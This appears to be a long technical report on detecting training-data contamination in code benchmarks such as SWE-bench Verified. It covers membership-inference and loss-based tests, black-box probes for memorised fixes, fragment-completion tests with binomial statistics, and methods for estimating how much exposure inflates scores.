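Pooling works because a large enough sample can reveal a tiny difference. If two groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between their averages. That gap is too small to be useful for judging one change, but with 1,000 changes in each group, its standard error is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045, so the gap is about four standard errors. With 100 changes in each group, it is only about 1.3 standard errors.

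On the Pythia models, the method correctly identified the training data for all 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 samples from each set and a threshold of p < 0.1. More than half of the parts needed only about 100 samples. The method gave no false alarms when the researchers compared two held-out sets. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues also conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on large language models only if it combines several documents.

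Dataset inference suits a lab that wants to check whether its exclusion list worked. It could show that a supposedly excluded repository was used in training, but not which of its pull requests are exposed. Its main assumption, that the comparison changes are similar to the repository's own, is also hard to satisfy. If they come from another team with a different coding style, the t-test result will reflect that difference and look like evidence of training.

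#### Stronger tests

Outsiders can't retrain a lab's model, but the lab could in principle train many reference models, some with a given text in their data and some without. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses many reference models on models of up to a billion parameters. It could detect training data, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Doing the same for a current frontier model would cost far more than searching its training data and give the lab less information.

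### Why code changes are hard cases

Code changes are short and each token's loss is noisy, so an average over 60 tokens is much less stable than one over 6,000. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, counted tokens in 2,000 Python functions and found that the language's syntax largely determines 38.4% of them, such as closing brackets and the colon after an `if`. Any competent model predicts these tokens whatever it trained on, so they carry no information about whether it trained on the change.

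Their test, SynPrune, ignores such tokens. On equal numbers of functions from inside and outside the training data, its AUC was about 0.6 for four models, while the AUC for average loss was between 0.33 and 0.44. Scores that far below 0.5 suggest a problem with the comparison. The functions from the training data averaged 14 lines and the others 25, and models tend to predict short functions less well because short functions provide less context.

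SynPrune's published formula counts a function as training data if its loss is *above* the threshold, the opposite of the usual rule. If that isn't a misprint, much of SynPrune's reported improvement may come from reversing the test. On one of the models, average loss had an AUC of 0.384, which becomes 0.616 when reversed, and SynPrune had an AUC of 0.613.

A larger evaluation, *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), got similar results with the usual tests. It tried nine tests on eight code models. On Python functions, eight of the nine had an average AUC between 0.51 and 0.61. Average loss, at 0.612, did slightly better than Min-K%. The researchers think this is probably because the first use of a variable name is improbable in any code, old or new, so Min-K% concentrates on tokens that do little to distinguish the two. In the restart example, `position` is such a token,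 with a loss of 3 bits under both models.

The ninth test, ReCaLL, measures how much a text's loss changes when unseen code is placed before it. It scored 0.796, but the researchers suspect it did well because the unseen code and the functions outside the training data both dated from 2024 or later. Another result also suggests that these tests detect something besides training. Average loss separated the two groups best on the CodeLlama models, but no public documentation shows that those models trained on the functions in question. They may well have, since the functions were public, but the result can't count as a confirmed detection.

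A test builder most needs to know how many exposed tasks a detection method finds at an acceptable rate of false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen functions, average loss flagged 10.6% of functions from the training data. In a set of 1,000 tasks of which 100 are exposed, it would flag about 11 exposed tasks and 45 clean ones. A lab that removed every flagged task would discard about four clean tasks for each exposed one and keep about 89 of the 100 exposed tasks.

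Renaming variables makes detection even harder. When Li, Wei and colleagues replaced variable names in the training functions with synonyms, the AUC of one version of Min-K% on StarCoder2-7B dropped from 0.604 to 0.539. Reformatting had little effect. A model trained on a copy of the restart fix with renamed variables could therefore have learned the solution without being flagged when tested on the original.

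### Comparing with an earlier model

If an earlier model wrote the reference change, its successor may assign the code a high probability without having trained on it, because the two models share training data and coding patterns. Average loss can't distinguish this case from one in which the successor did train on the code.

As a control, the lab can score the same change with an earlier model that it knows was not exposed to the change. For model-written code, the best choice is often the model that wrote it, if that model's training ended before the task existed. If the restart fix has an average loss of 0.5 bits under that model and 0.45 under its successor, the code is simply typical of the model family. A loss of 0.1 bits under the successor would be suspicious.

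A suitable reference model should have trained on similar data without the text in question. Outside researchers struggle to find one because, as Duan and colleagues point out, independently collected web datasets overlap too much. A lab with good records can choose one of its own older models and check what that model trained on.

The newer model will also predict most code better, so a lower loss isn't suspicious in itself. The lab should compare the drop for the suspect change with the drop for similar clean changes:

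excess drop = (L_old − L_new for this change) − (average of L_old − L_new for clean changes)

For example, the loss on the restart fix might fall from 1.3 to 0.9 bits, a drop of 0.4. If the loss on 200 clean changes of about the same length falls by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the drop for the restart fix is 0.1 above average, or half a standard deviation. If the drops are normally distributed, nearly a third of clean changes would have a drop at least as large, so the result is no evidence of exposure.

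Familiarity with the repository can still distort the comparison. If only the newer model trained on the codebase, it will predict the names of functions and settings better, so its loss will drop on every change. Researchers can control for most of this by comparing the final model with a checkpoint from the same training run, saved just before the suspect data was added. The two have almost the same knowledge and style, so a sharp drop in loss on one group of changes but not on comparable ones is fairly good evidence of contamination.

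The lab should also score the text in the format in which it may have appeared in training. For a suspected training example made from the pull request, the lab should provide the original code and description as context and calculate the loss only on the changed tokens.

### After reinforcement learning

Loss tests work only if training made a particular text more probable. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't make the engineer's change more probable, because it rewards whatever solution the model found, which may look nothing like that change. A model that has practised the restart task 200 times may solve it reliably while giving the engineer's change no more probability than before.

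In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested contamination detection methods on mathematics and logic problems. They added some of the problems to the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models and held back others. Average loss and two versions of Min-K% had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53, even when applied to the models' own answers.

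Their alternative, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's behaviour to one rewarded approach. The tester records the model's most confident answer, shows it to the model and asks for a different solution. The tester then calculates the entropy at each token of both answers, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible continuations. If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the model has probably repeated an approach it learned in training. Self-Critique raised the average AUC to 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other, which is still too low to tell which individual tasks a model trained on. The study also didn't test code. Many small bug fixes have only one sensible solution, so a model might repeat itself on those even if it had never trained on them.

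A lab can also examine the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for contamination in the representations that a model computes at each layer. Among other differences, these representations were more sensitive to small changes in the input on problems the model had practised. The method detected contamination better than tests based on the model's output. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also uses internal access, and finds that practice is more visible in how the model behaves on a prompt than in how well it predicts a fixed answer.

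*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers mixed 64 mathematics problems into 640 practice prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model and held back 64 others. Loss tests had little to detect afterwards. Yet the model's accuracy was 17.0% on the practised problems and 8.8% on the others, and the gap between the two groups had grown from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so its size is very uncertain. For practice tasks, the lab's own training records remain far better evidence than any of these tests. Where those records are incomplete, the model's answers are a more promising source of evidence than its probabilities.

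## Testing a model through its answers

A tester who can only send prompts to a model, and gets no probabilities back, can still look for signs of recall in its answers. The tester can ask for details of a solution, remove words from code for the model to fill in, or compare several attempts at the same task. These tests may still detect contamination after reinforcement learning, when loss tests usually don't.

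These tests need the same sealed environment as the evaluation itself, but sealing doesn't remove what the model already knows. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises the benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. Its developers repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks and now grade every change in a clean container. This stops models from retrieving fixes during the test, but the fixes are older than the models, which may have memorised them in training.

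### Asking for details of the solution

OpenAI began its audit of SWE-bench Verified because it was suspicious of GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One was the Django task whose hidden tests require the `edit_only` parameter. GPT-5.2 gave the parameter's name and roughly when Django introduced it. This is good evidence of recall because the name is arbitrary and the task description doesn't explicitly ask for the parameter. It doesn't show whether the model had trained on the fix itself or only on the release notes, but either could be enough to pass.

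OpenAI then searched for such knowledge systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference change and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and it could vary its instructions, its questions and the prefill, a few words placed at the start of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

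All three models reproduced reference changes or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model and no counts, so the audit doesn't show how common this was. The three examples also differ in how strong they are as evidence.

Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence of contamination. GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task identifier and asked for the task's description and fix. Gemini answered with the correct change to two patterns that check usernames, including the file and line numbers, none of which it could have worked out from the prompt.

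GPT-5.2 also received part of the description, which said that Django's login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model proposed returning early if the username *or the password* is missing, although the hint suggests only the username check. OpenAI calls the answer the exact reference change, but the model put the check at the top of the function, while the engineers put it after a step that looks for the username under another name. The model's version could turn away someone who logs in with an email address instead of a username. The model had apparently memorized the condition but not its position in the function.

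Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The pull request with the fix deleted those lines, so a model trained only on an older snapshot of the file could have quoted them too. The quotation is strong evidence that the model had seen the repository, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

This kind of test can produce false alarms because the questioner has the answer and, over 15 turns, can steer the model towards it without stating it. A model that guesses many times will also sometimes guess right. The second judge reduces false alarms but can't show how often they occur. A lab could measure their rate by running the same procedure on tasks newer than all of the model's training data, where every "strong" rating is a false alarm.

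The test also misses some contamination. A model may be unable to recite a fix on request but still reproduce it when given the surrounding code, or it may refuse to recite anything. OpenAI deliberately chose models that don't reason at length before answering, so the results may not hold for models that do.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts questioned the model by splitting each task description in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and revealing them one round at a time, from general to specific. The model also had the task identifier but couldn't see the repository. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the hidden solution and counted only details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompts. They distinguished between recall of files or names, of the logic of the fix, and of actual lines from the patch or tests.

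Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The second figure is more useful for judging exposure, since a model can often name the right file through familiarity alone. The experiment didn't include tasks that were new to the models, so some of what the experts counted as recall may have been good guessing.

### Naming the file

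A much simpler test is to give a model only the bug report and ask which file contains the bug. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) reports in its abstract that the best models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that the corresponding maximum for repositories outside the benchmark was 53%.

The second figure shows how much of the first could be explained without contamination. Bug reports often name a module or include an error message with a path in it, and programmers choose predictable file names. A model told that a training program loses its place after a restart might well suggest `checkpoint.py` without having seen the repository. The outside repositories may also have been in the models' training data, so 53% may be higher than guessing alone would produce.

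The gap between the two figures suggests that the models knew the benchmark's repositories better than other repositories. The gap doesn't show that they knew the fixes, because anyone familiar with Django knows where its username checks are. The test also misses exposure if the model remembers the change but not its location, or remembers a path that engineers have since renamed.

Liang and colleagues ran a second test that checks more directly whether the model remembers the solution. They gave the model the bug report and the current file's context, and asked it to reproduce the function as it stood after the fix. An exact match on a long function is hard to explain without recall, but a model could match a three-line function without having seen it, because there may be only one natural way to write it.

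Asking a model to name files is most useful to a lab for checking whether a reserved component stayed out of training. If it did, the model should name that component's files no more often than it names files in comparable components written after the training cutoff.

### Completing rare fragments

To assess exposure, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether the model trained on the repository, then checks whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's training data cutoff.

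The first part asks the model to complete fragments of code. A useful fragment meets three conditions:

- It occurs more than once in the repository, because models memorise repeated text more easily.
- It ends in a word that few other repositories contain.
- The text before that word gives little clue to it.

Suppose a dozen files in the company's repository contain the line `# owner: quillback`, and Quillback is a team's internal name. The tester gives the model the text up to `# owner:` and collects many responses. If any of them contains `quillback`, the line counts as a hit. Common words would be poor targets because a model could guess them.

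All three conditions matter. In a trial on one model, dropping the requirement for repetition cut the test's detection rate for training repositories from 100% to 43%, and dropping the requirement for uninformative context raised its false-positive rate from 0% to 32%.

#### The binomial test

A model will complete a few fragments correctly by chance, so the tester needs to know how many hits to expect from a repository the model never trained on. If the chance rate is P₀, the probability of at least k hits in n fragments is

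p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i fragments out of n. Suppose the model gets 6 hits in 20, and the chance rate is 10%. Chance alone would produce 2 hits on average. The probability of exactly 6 is about 0.0089, of exactly 7 about 0.0020, and of 8 or more about 0.0004, so

p ≈ 0.0089 + 0.0020 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.011

Such a result would occur about once in 90 tests of repositories the model hadn't trained on. But it depends heavily on the chance rate:

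| Chance rate | p for 6 hits in 20 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.20 |

The same six hits are unremarkable if the chance rate is 20%. The test worked best with chance rates of about 8% for Python and 20% for Java, which is more regular and so easier to predict. For closed models, Wu and colleagues measured each model's chance rate on repositories newer than its training cutoff.

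The formula also assumes that the fragments are independent. If all six hits come from one notice that engineers copied into six files, they are one piece of evidence. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicate fragments for this reason, but the remaining dependence still makes p too small.

#### Checking whether the fix survived

The second part checks, without using the model, whether the public snapshot of the repository at the training cutoff contains the fix. The software removes comments and formatting differences, finds the function that the fix changed, and compares the lines. If every line of the fix has a close counterpart in the snapshot, the software counts the fix as present. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the snapshot's version of the code into the old, faulty program and runs the benchmark's tests. If the tests pass, the snapshot contained an equivalent fix.

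This works because developers usually train on recent snapshots, and fixes tend to stay in the code. The Stack v2, a public dataset, contains all 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the benchmark's fixes.

#### How accurate it is

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models and six bug-fixing benchmarks. It had an AUC of about 0.9 and a false-positive rate of about 0.1 or less. Four tests based on the models' probabilities mostly scored close to 0.5.

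These figures don't show that the method detects what a model remembers. The researchers counted a task as exposed if its fix was in The Stack v2, which consists of repository snapshots. The second part of the method looks for the fix in a snapshot from about the same date, so it should usually match that label whatever the model learned, and it gives the same result for all three models. The labels may also be slightly wrong for the original StarCoder and CodeGen2, which came out in May 2023, before The Stack v2's September 2023 cutoff.

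The first part does test the model. On the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, it separated training repositories from others almost perfectly. But probability tests also did much better on whole repositories than on individual fixes, and comparison with a reference model reached an AUC of 0.99 on one model. The repositories used as non-training examples were all newer than the training data, so age may have helped both methods.

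Code reuse caused 90.3% of the first part's false alarms. A new repository may contain code copied from an older project that the model trained on, so the model has memorised those fragments from the older project. In a company, a new program that starts as a copy of an old one would cause the same error.

Of the fixes that the second part misses, 87.0% were in an older snapshot or a fork but had disappeared by the cutoff, and the rest had been heavily rewritten. The method also doesn't look for bug reports, discussions or other text that gives away a solution without containing its code.

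Wu and colleagues applied the first part to closed models and found that every one had trained on the repositories of both benchmarks in the study. This is unsurprising for such popular projects, but it means that the flags for individual tasks came entirely from dates and code history. Such a flag is good evidence that the fix was available for training, but not that the model can use it. The researchers examined 30 flagged tasks that all ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified had failed. In 16 of them, the systems had looked for the bug in the wrong place.

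### Solving the same task several times

A model that has memorised a fix may give the same answer every time, while one that works out a solution should vary more. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each task five times in separate sessions so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Song set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but answers can still differ at that setting because of small variations in how the hardware processes requests.

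Song combined three measurements into a contamination score:

score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity to the reference change, d is how much the five answers differ from one another, and s is how much their similarity to the reference varies. Song treated scores of 0.6 or more as signs of contamination.

On each of two Django tasks, the model gave exactly the same answer in all five sessions, within six seconds and without any written analysis. It saw only the bug report, not the repository, yet its answers closely matched the reference changes. In separate runs with the repository, all ten attempts passed the tests. On six other tasks, the model began with analysis and wrote varied solutions. On the ninth, it gave nearly identical answers that didn't resemble the reference change, perhaps because it had memorised a different proposal.

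This very clean-looking result has other possible explanations. One of the two Django tasks is the change to the username patterns that Gemini recited for OpenAI. The description in Gemini's answer already states what the new pattern should be. If the real description does too, any competent model would write nearly the same short fix each time. The repeated answers were also much shorter, with at most 256 tokens on the Django tasks compared with more than 1,000 for the varied answers, so they had fewer places to diverge.

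Song reports p ≈ 0.012 for the separation between contaminated and genuine answers. But the study assigned tasks to these two groups based partly on the behaviour it was measuring, so this figure overstates the evidence. The score also gives 0.5 to any model that always writes the same patch, even if the patch has nothing in common with the reference.

Song also concludes that one of three earlier contamination labels was a false positive. The label was for the Astropy task on which Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted deleted code to OpenAI. Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions to the same task. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the original label concerned a different model and a model can know the old code without knowing the fix.

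The test will miss a model that remembers the main idea but writes it differently each time, or one that recalls the fix and then explains it at length. Models trained to reason before answering may give such explanations by default, so the absence of analysis is a poor general criterion. The test is most useful for long changes with several reasonable designs, where five identical answers would be surprising.

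### Comparing the answer with the reference change

Testers can also compare a model's successful solutions with the reference changes, which costs little because they already have both. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did this for a benchmark based on open-source code. They calculated the Jaccard similarity between the lines each solution added and those the reference change added:

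| Type of task | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Many of these tasks specify the interface the new code must have, so correct solutions share some lines. Someone writing tests has more freedom to choose names and cases, so the difference between the two types of task probably reflects the tasks themselves more than the models' memory.

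Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the results are inconsistent with verbatim memorisation but don't prove that there was no contamination. An average can hide a few copied solutions. If a model copied one solution in ten exactly and scored 0.28 for similarity on the rest, its average would still be 0.35. A tester should therefore look at the individual scores, especially those near 1.

High similarity is ambiguous too. *PatchBench* (2026) measured how closely models' fixes for security flaws resembled the developers' fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded a similarity threshold of 0.75 on 8.3% of its patches when it worked alone without the repository, and on 22.0% when it worked as an agent with the full repository. *PatchBench* treats this as a sign that agents make memorisation a greater threat. The repository may have helped the model recall fixes, but the model could also see which helper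 functions, names and error messages the project uses. Following these conventions would make its patches more like the developers' even if it had not memorised the fixes.

Low similarity doesn't rule out exposure. The hardest part of the fix is working out that the restart program should save its place in the data. A model that has memorized this can still name the saved position `resume_offset`, put it in a different function and produce a patch that shares hardly a line with the engineer's.

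A low solve rate doesn't rule out exposure either. In *MPC-Patch-Bench*, Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026) tested models on 205 fixes to software for computing with encrypted or secret data. The best model solved 47 of them (22.9%), which they consider too low for recall to be the main explanation. The result does show that the model hadn't memorised every fix in a usable form, but we can't tell from the solve rate how many of the 47 it solved from memory.

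### Adapting the tests to private code

These tests can give stronger evidence for private code than for public code. Thousands of websites mention Django's function names, so a model can learn them without training on Django's code. An internal name such as `quillback` may occur nowhere outside the company, in which case a model that produces it without a cue was almost certainly trained on company material.

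A lab can measure the chance rate with other companies' models, provided the code has never leaked and those companies never trained on it. It should use models it can download and run on its own machines, because sending prompts to a competitor's service would disclose the code. If such a model completes 20 of 200 fragments, the chance rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points. Twenty fragments would be too few, because 2 hits in 20 are compatible with a chance rate from about 1% to 32%.

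The outside model may also be worse at guessing than the lab's new model. The lab can check by giving both models fragments of code written after the new model's training ended. If the new model completes more of these fragments too, the lab should use its rate on them as the chance rate.

If a lab deliberately trained an internal model on the repository, a repository test only confirms what the lab already knows. The lab has to ask about details that first appeared with the reference change, such as the name `data_position` and the exact words of the warning in the restart fix. It could describe the bug, show the line up to `saved.get("`, and collect 100 completions from the new model and 100 from a model whose training ended before the fix. The prompt must leave out any later code that contains the name.

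Suppose the new model writes `data_position` 30 times and the older one 4 times. The new model may have seen the restart fix in training, or it may be better at guessing the company's names. The lab can check by repeating the test on 50 changes made after the new model's training ended. If the new model also guesses those names far more often than the older one does, the result for the restart fix isn't suspicious. If the older model had written `data_position` 28 times, the most likely explanation would be that both models prefer that name.

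If an earlier model wrote the reference change, shared habits can also lead its successor to give five identical answers close to the reference. The lab should use the earlier model as a control, as with loss tests.

If a lab copies OpenAI's procedure, the questioner's transcripts will pair each task with its solution, so the lab has to keep them out of all future training data.

### How many flags are right

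Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few tasks are exposed. Suppose 50 of a lab's 1,000 tasks are exposed, and the test detects 90% of exposed tasks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **140** | **860** | **1,000** |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are right. The test is better at identifying clean tasks, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged tasks are exposed. If 500 of the tasks were exposed instead, the same test would flag 450 exposed tasks and 50 clean ones, and 90% of its flags would be right. This is why flags are more credible on an old public benchmark than on code that a lab has tried to exclude from training.

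The total number of flags can still be useful for estimating how many tasks are exposed:

exposed share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the lab believed the rate was 12% instead of 10%, it would estimate that 2.6% of the tasks were exposed, about half the true figure.

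A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, it would confirm about 50 of the 140 flags, and about four-fifths of those would be correct. But tests based on the model's answers rarely have independent errors. When a fix is short and obvious, the model's attempts are identical and very similar to the reference change, so both tests will wrongly flag the same tasks. A search of the training data is a better follow-up because it doesn't depend on how predictable the fix is.

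If the lab can't search the data, it may drop all 140 flagged tasks. That leaves very few exposed tasks, but it also removes 95 clean ones, which are probably easier than average because the test tends to flag predictable fixes. The solve rate on the remaining tasks would then fall even if the model had gained nothing from exposure.

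## Estimating how much exposure raised the score

A lab that knows which tasks were exposed still has to work out how many of them the model would have solved anyway. The number of percentage points that exposure adds to a score is the score's inflation:

inflation = share of tasks exposed × gain in solve rate on those tasks

If 30% of the tasks were exposed, and exposure raised the solve rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, it raised the overall score by 0.30 × 20, or 6 points. A reported score of 56% would have been 50% without exposure.

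The gain is the difference between the model's actual solve rate on the exposed tasks and the rate it would have had without training on the solutions. Nobody can measure the second rate directly, because the model did train on them. A lab has to estimate it from other tasks, from altered copies of the same tasks, or from another model. Each substitute introduces its own errors, which probably explain much of the disagreement among published results.

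### Removing the exposed tasks

The simplest method is to drop the exposed tasks and see how far the score falls. The drop usually isn't equal to the inflation, because the exposed tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest to begin with:

drop = inflation + share of tasks exposed × difficulty gap

The difficulty gap is how much more often the model would have solved the exposed tasks than the clean ones if it had trained on neither. Suppose the gap in the example above were 10 points. The drop would then be 6 + 0.30 × 10 = 9 points, and a lab that treated the whole drop as inflation would overestimate the inflation by 50%.

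Wu and colleagues measured such drops for 159 leaderboard submissions, using BenchChecker to flag tasks whose fixes were still in the public code at the model's training cutoff. Among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, solve rates on tasks rated at one to four hours of work fell by 20% to 29% in relative terms. The overall solve rate fell by 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, but by only 5.2% for Doubao-Seed in 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory.

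The trend looks different in percentage points. The table uses the counts that Wu and colleagues published for each model's best submission. Its last column also corrects for the mix of easy and hard tasks, by weighting the remaining tasks to match the original benchmark:

| Model | All 500 tasks | Tasks left | Relative drop | Drop in points | Drop with the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
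| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

GPT-4's relative drop is eight times Doubao-Seed's, but its drop in points is only a little more than twice as large. Much of the difference in relative drop comes from Doubao-Seed's higher starting score, which makes the same drop in points a smaller percentage. Doubao-Seed also has the smallest relative drop of the six models from 2025, and the largest is 14.7%.

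The mix of tasks matters because the filter removed proportionally more easy ones. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8.4% of the benchmark but 14.4% of the tasks left for Doubao-Seed after filtering. That change in mix alone accounts for more than two-thirds of its 4.1-point drop. Difficulty could also explain part of the rest, since tasks in the same time bracket can differ a lot.

The result for the harder tasks comes from very few cases. The benchmark has 42 tasks of one to four hours, and the filter left 21 to 25 of them for each of the top ten submissions. Claude 4's best submission solved 6 of the 25 remaining tasks (24%) and 8 of the 17 removed ones (47%). The difference is 23 points, with a 95% margin of about 29 points either way. All ten submissions show a drop, but they attempted the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models, so their agreement adds little evidence. Wu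 and colleagues conclude that models depend more on memory as tasks get harder. This may be true, but 42 tasks are too few to establish it.

#### Errors in the flags

A filter that misses exposed tasks makes the drop too small, because the remaining tasks aren't all clean. With no difficulty gap,

drop = gain × (share exposed among all tasks − share exposed among the remaining tasks)

If exposure raises the score on exposed tasks by 20 points and 30% of all tasks were exposed, removing every exposed task lowers the overall score by 6 points. If some are missed and make up 10% of the remaining tasks, the score drops by only 4 points.

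This may affect BenchChecker more for newer models. It left 129 tasks for GPT-4o and 174 for Claude 4, which has a later cutoff. Engineers had probably rewritten or removed the fixes for the additional 45 tasks by the time of the later snapshot. Most of the fixes predate 2023, so these tasks can't have been too new for Claude 4. The model may still have trained on older copies of the code with those fixes, in which case some of its supposedly clean tasks were exposed and the decline since 2024 is partly an artefact of the filter.

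Wrongly removing clean tasks is less serious. It widens the margin of error, but it biases the drop only if those tasks are easier or harder than average.

### Filtering by signs of memorisation

A developer can also filter tasks by examining its model's answers. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview does this for SWE-bench. A Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that the model under test had memorised it, giving weight to copied code and distinctive comments and discounting overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If a patch from any of the compared models scored above a threshold, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them.

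Mythos Preview kept its lead at every threshold, according to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the card's capability results. Before filtering, it solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three text-based versions of SWE-bench.

This is fairly good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the improvement from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence about either score by itself. If exposure had raised both models' scores by 10 points, the lead would be the same as with no exposure. A lab can't use a stable lead to judge whether a model can do its engineers' work, because that judgement depends on the level of the score.

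A lead can also survive filtering when memorisation did produce it. *anthropic-error*, a short simulation by kmdupr33 on GitHub, models such a case. An older model solves about 80% of 500 problems. A newer one solves the same problems plus half of the rest, and its patches for the additional problems get higher memorisation scores. Under these assumptions, the newer model leads by about 10 points before filtering and by about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7. It stays ahead because the scores are noisy and some patches for the additional problems fall below the threshold.

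How much the lead shrinks is therefore more informative than whether it disappears. Mythos Preview's 13-point lead on SWE-bench Verified shrank by at most 3.5 points, proportionally about half as much as in the simulation, although the simulated filter also removes more problems. Its lead on SWE-Bench Pro is more reassuring because it was larger, at 24 points, and OpenAI had found contamination on that benchmark to be rarer and milder.

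Like other comparisons of code, this filter misses a model that remembers the diagnosis and writes its own fix.

### Testing on altered copies

A lab can avoid most of the difficulty gap by comparing each exposed task with an altered copy. Yang and colleagues did this when they tested LLaMA and StarCoder, using copies with different function and variable names but the same logic and about the same length. With 100 examples for each test, they found a gain only when the training data paired each problem with its solution.

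The average relative gain of 13.41% for paired data corresponds to at most a few points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. When writing Java functions from descriptions, LLaMA scored 35.16 on the originals and 30.75 on the copies, and StarCoder scored 35.27 and 32.84. Nobody can convert these differences into a change in solve rate.

The main explanation is probably not that the altered names were less natural and therefore harder to predict. Yang and colleagues altered names in the same way for the unpaired material and found no significant difference there.

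Anthropic did something similar for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Most of the question-answer pairs were in the training data. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on rewritten ones, and the other models also did slightly better on the rewritten questions. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that there were 100 rewritten questions, which gives the second score a margin of error of about 7 points. A few points of inflation could have gone unnoticed, especially if the rewritten questions were a little easier, but large-scale exposure evidently didn't produce a large gain. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, Anthropic found many of the images in the training data and couldn't easily replace them with equivalent ones, so it left the result out of the card.

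Code changes are hard to alter in a way that removes the benefit of exposure without changing the difficulty. If a lab renames `data_position` throughout the restart task, a model that memorised the exact patch loses its advantage, but one that learned the diagnosis keeps it. Because the second model still benefits from exposure on the altered task, comparing its scores on the two versions underestimates how much exposure raised the original score. A more thorough alteration would need a different bug with a different cause, and nobody could guarantee that the new bug was equally hard.

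### Forgetting

Yang and colleagues also contaminated training data deliberately, but only for two small models, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and GPT-2 (150 million). They trained each model from scratch twice, once with the test material in the pretraining data and once without. This comparison isolates the effect of exposure better than any of the others, because the two versions are otherwise the same.

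Before any fine-tuning, the GPT-2 model pretrained on paired problems and solutions had BLEU scores 54% higher on average than those of an otherwise identical uncontaminated model. For Java generation, its score was more than double the uncontaminated model's, at 4.72 compared with 2.15, but this was still very poor.

The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples of each task, repeated 50 times. With only 500 examples, it generally lasted for the first few repetitions and then faded. Later training can evidently remove the benefit of earlier exposure. The contaminated model may have forgotten the answers, or the clean model may have become good enough that remembering them no longer helped. The scores don't show which happened, but in either case the final score wasn't inflated.

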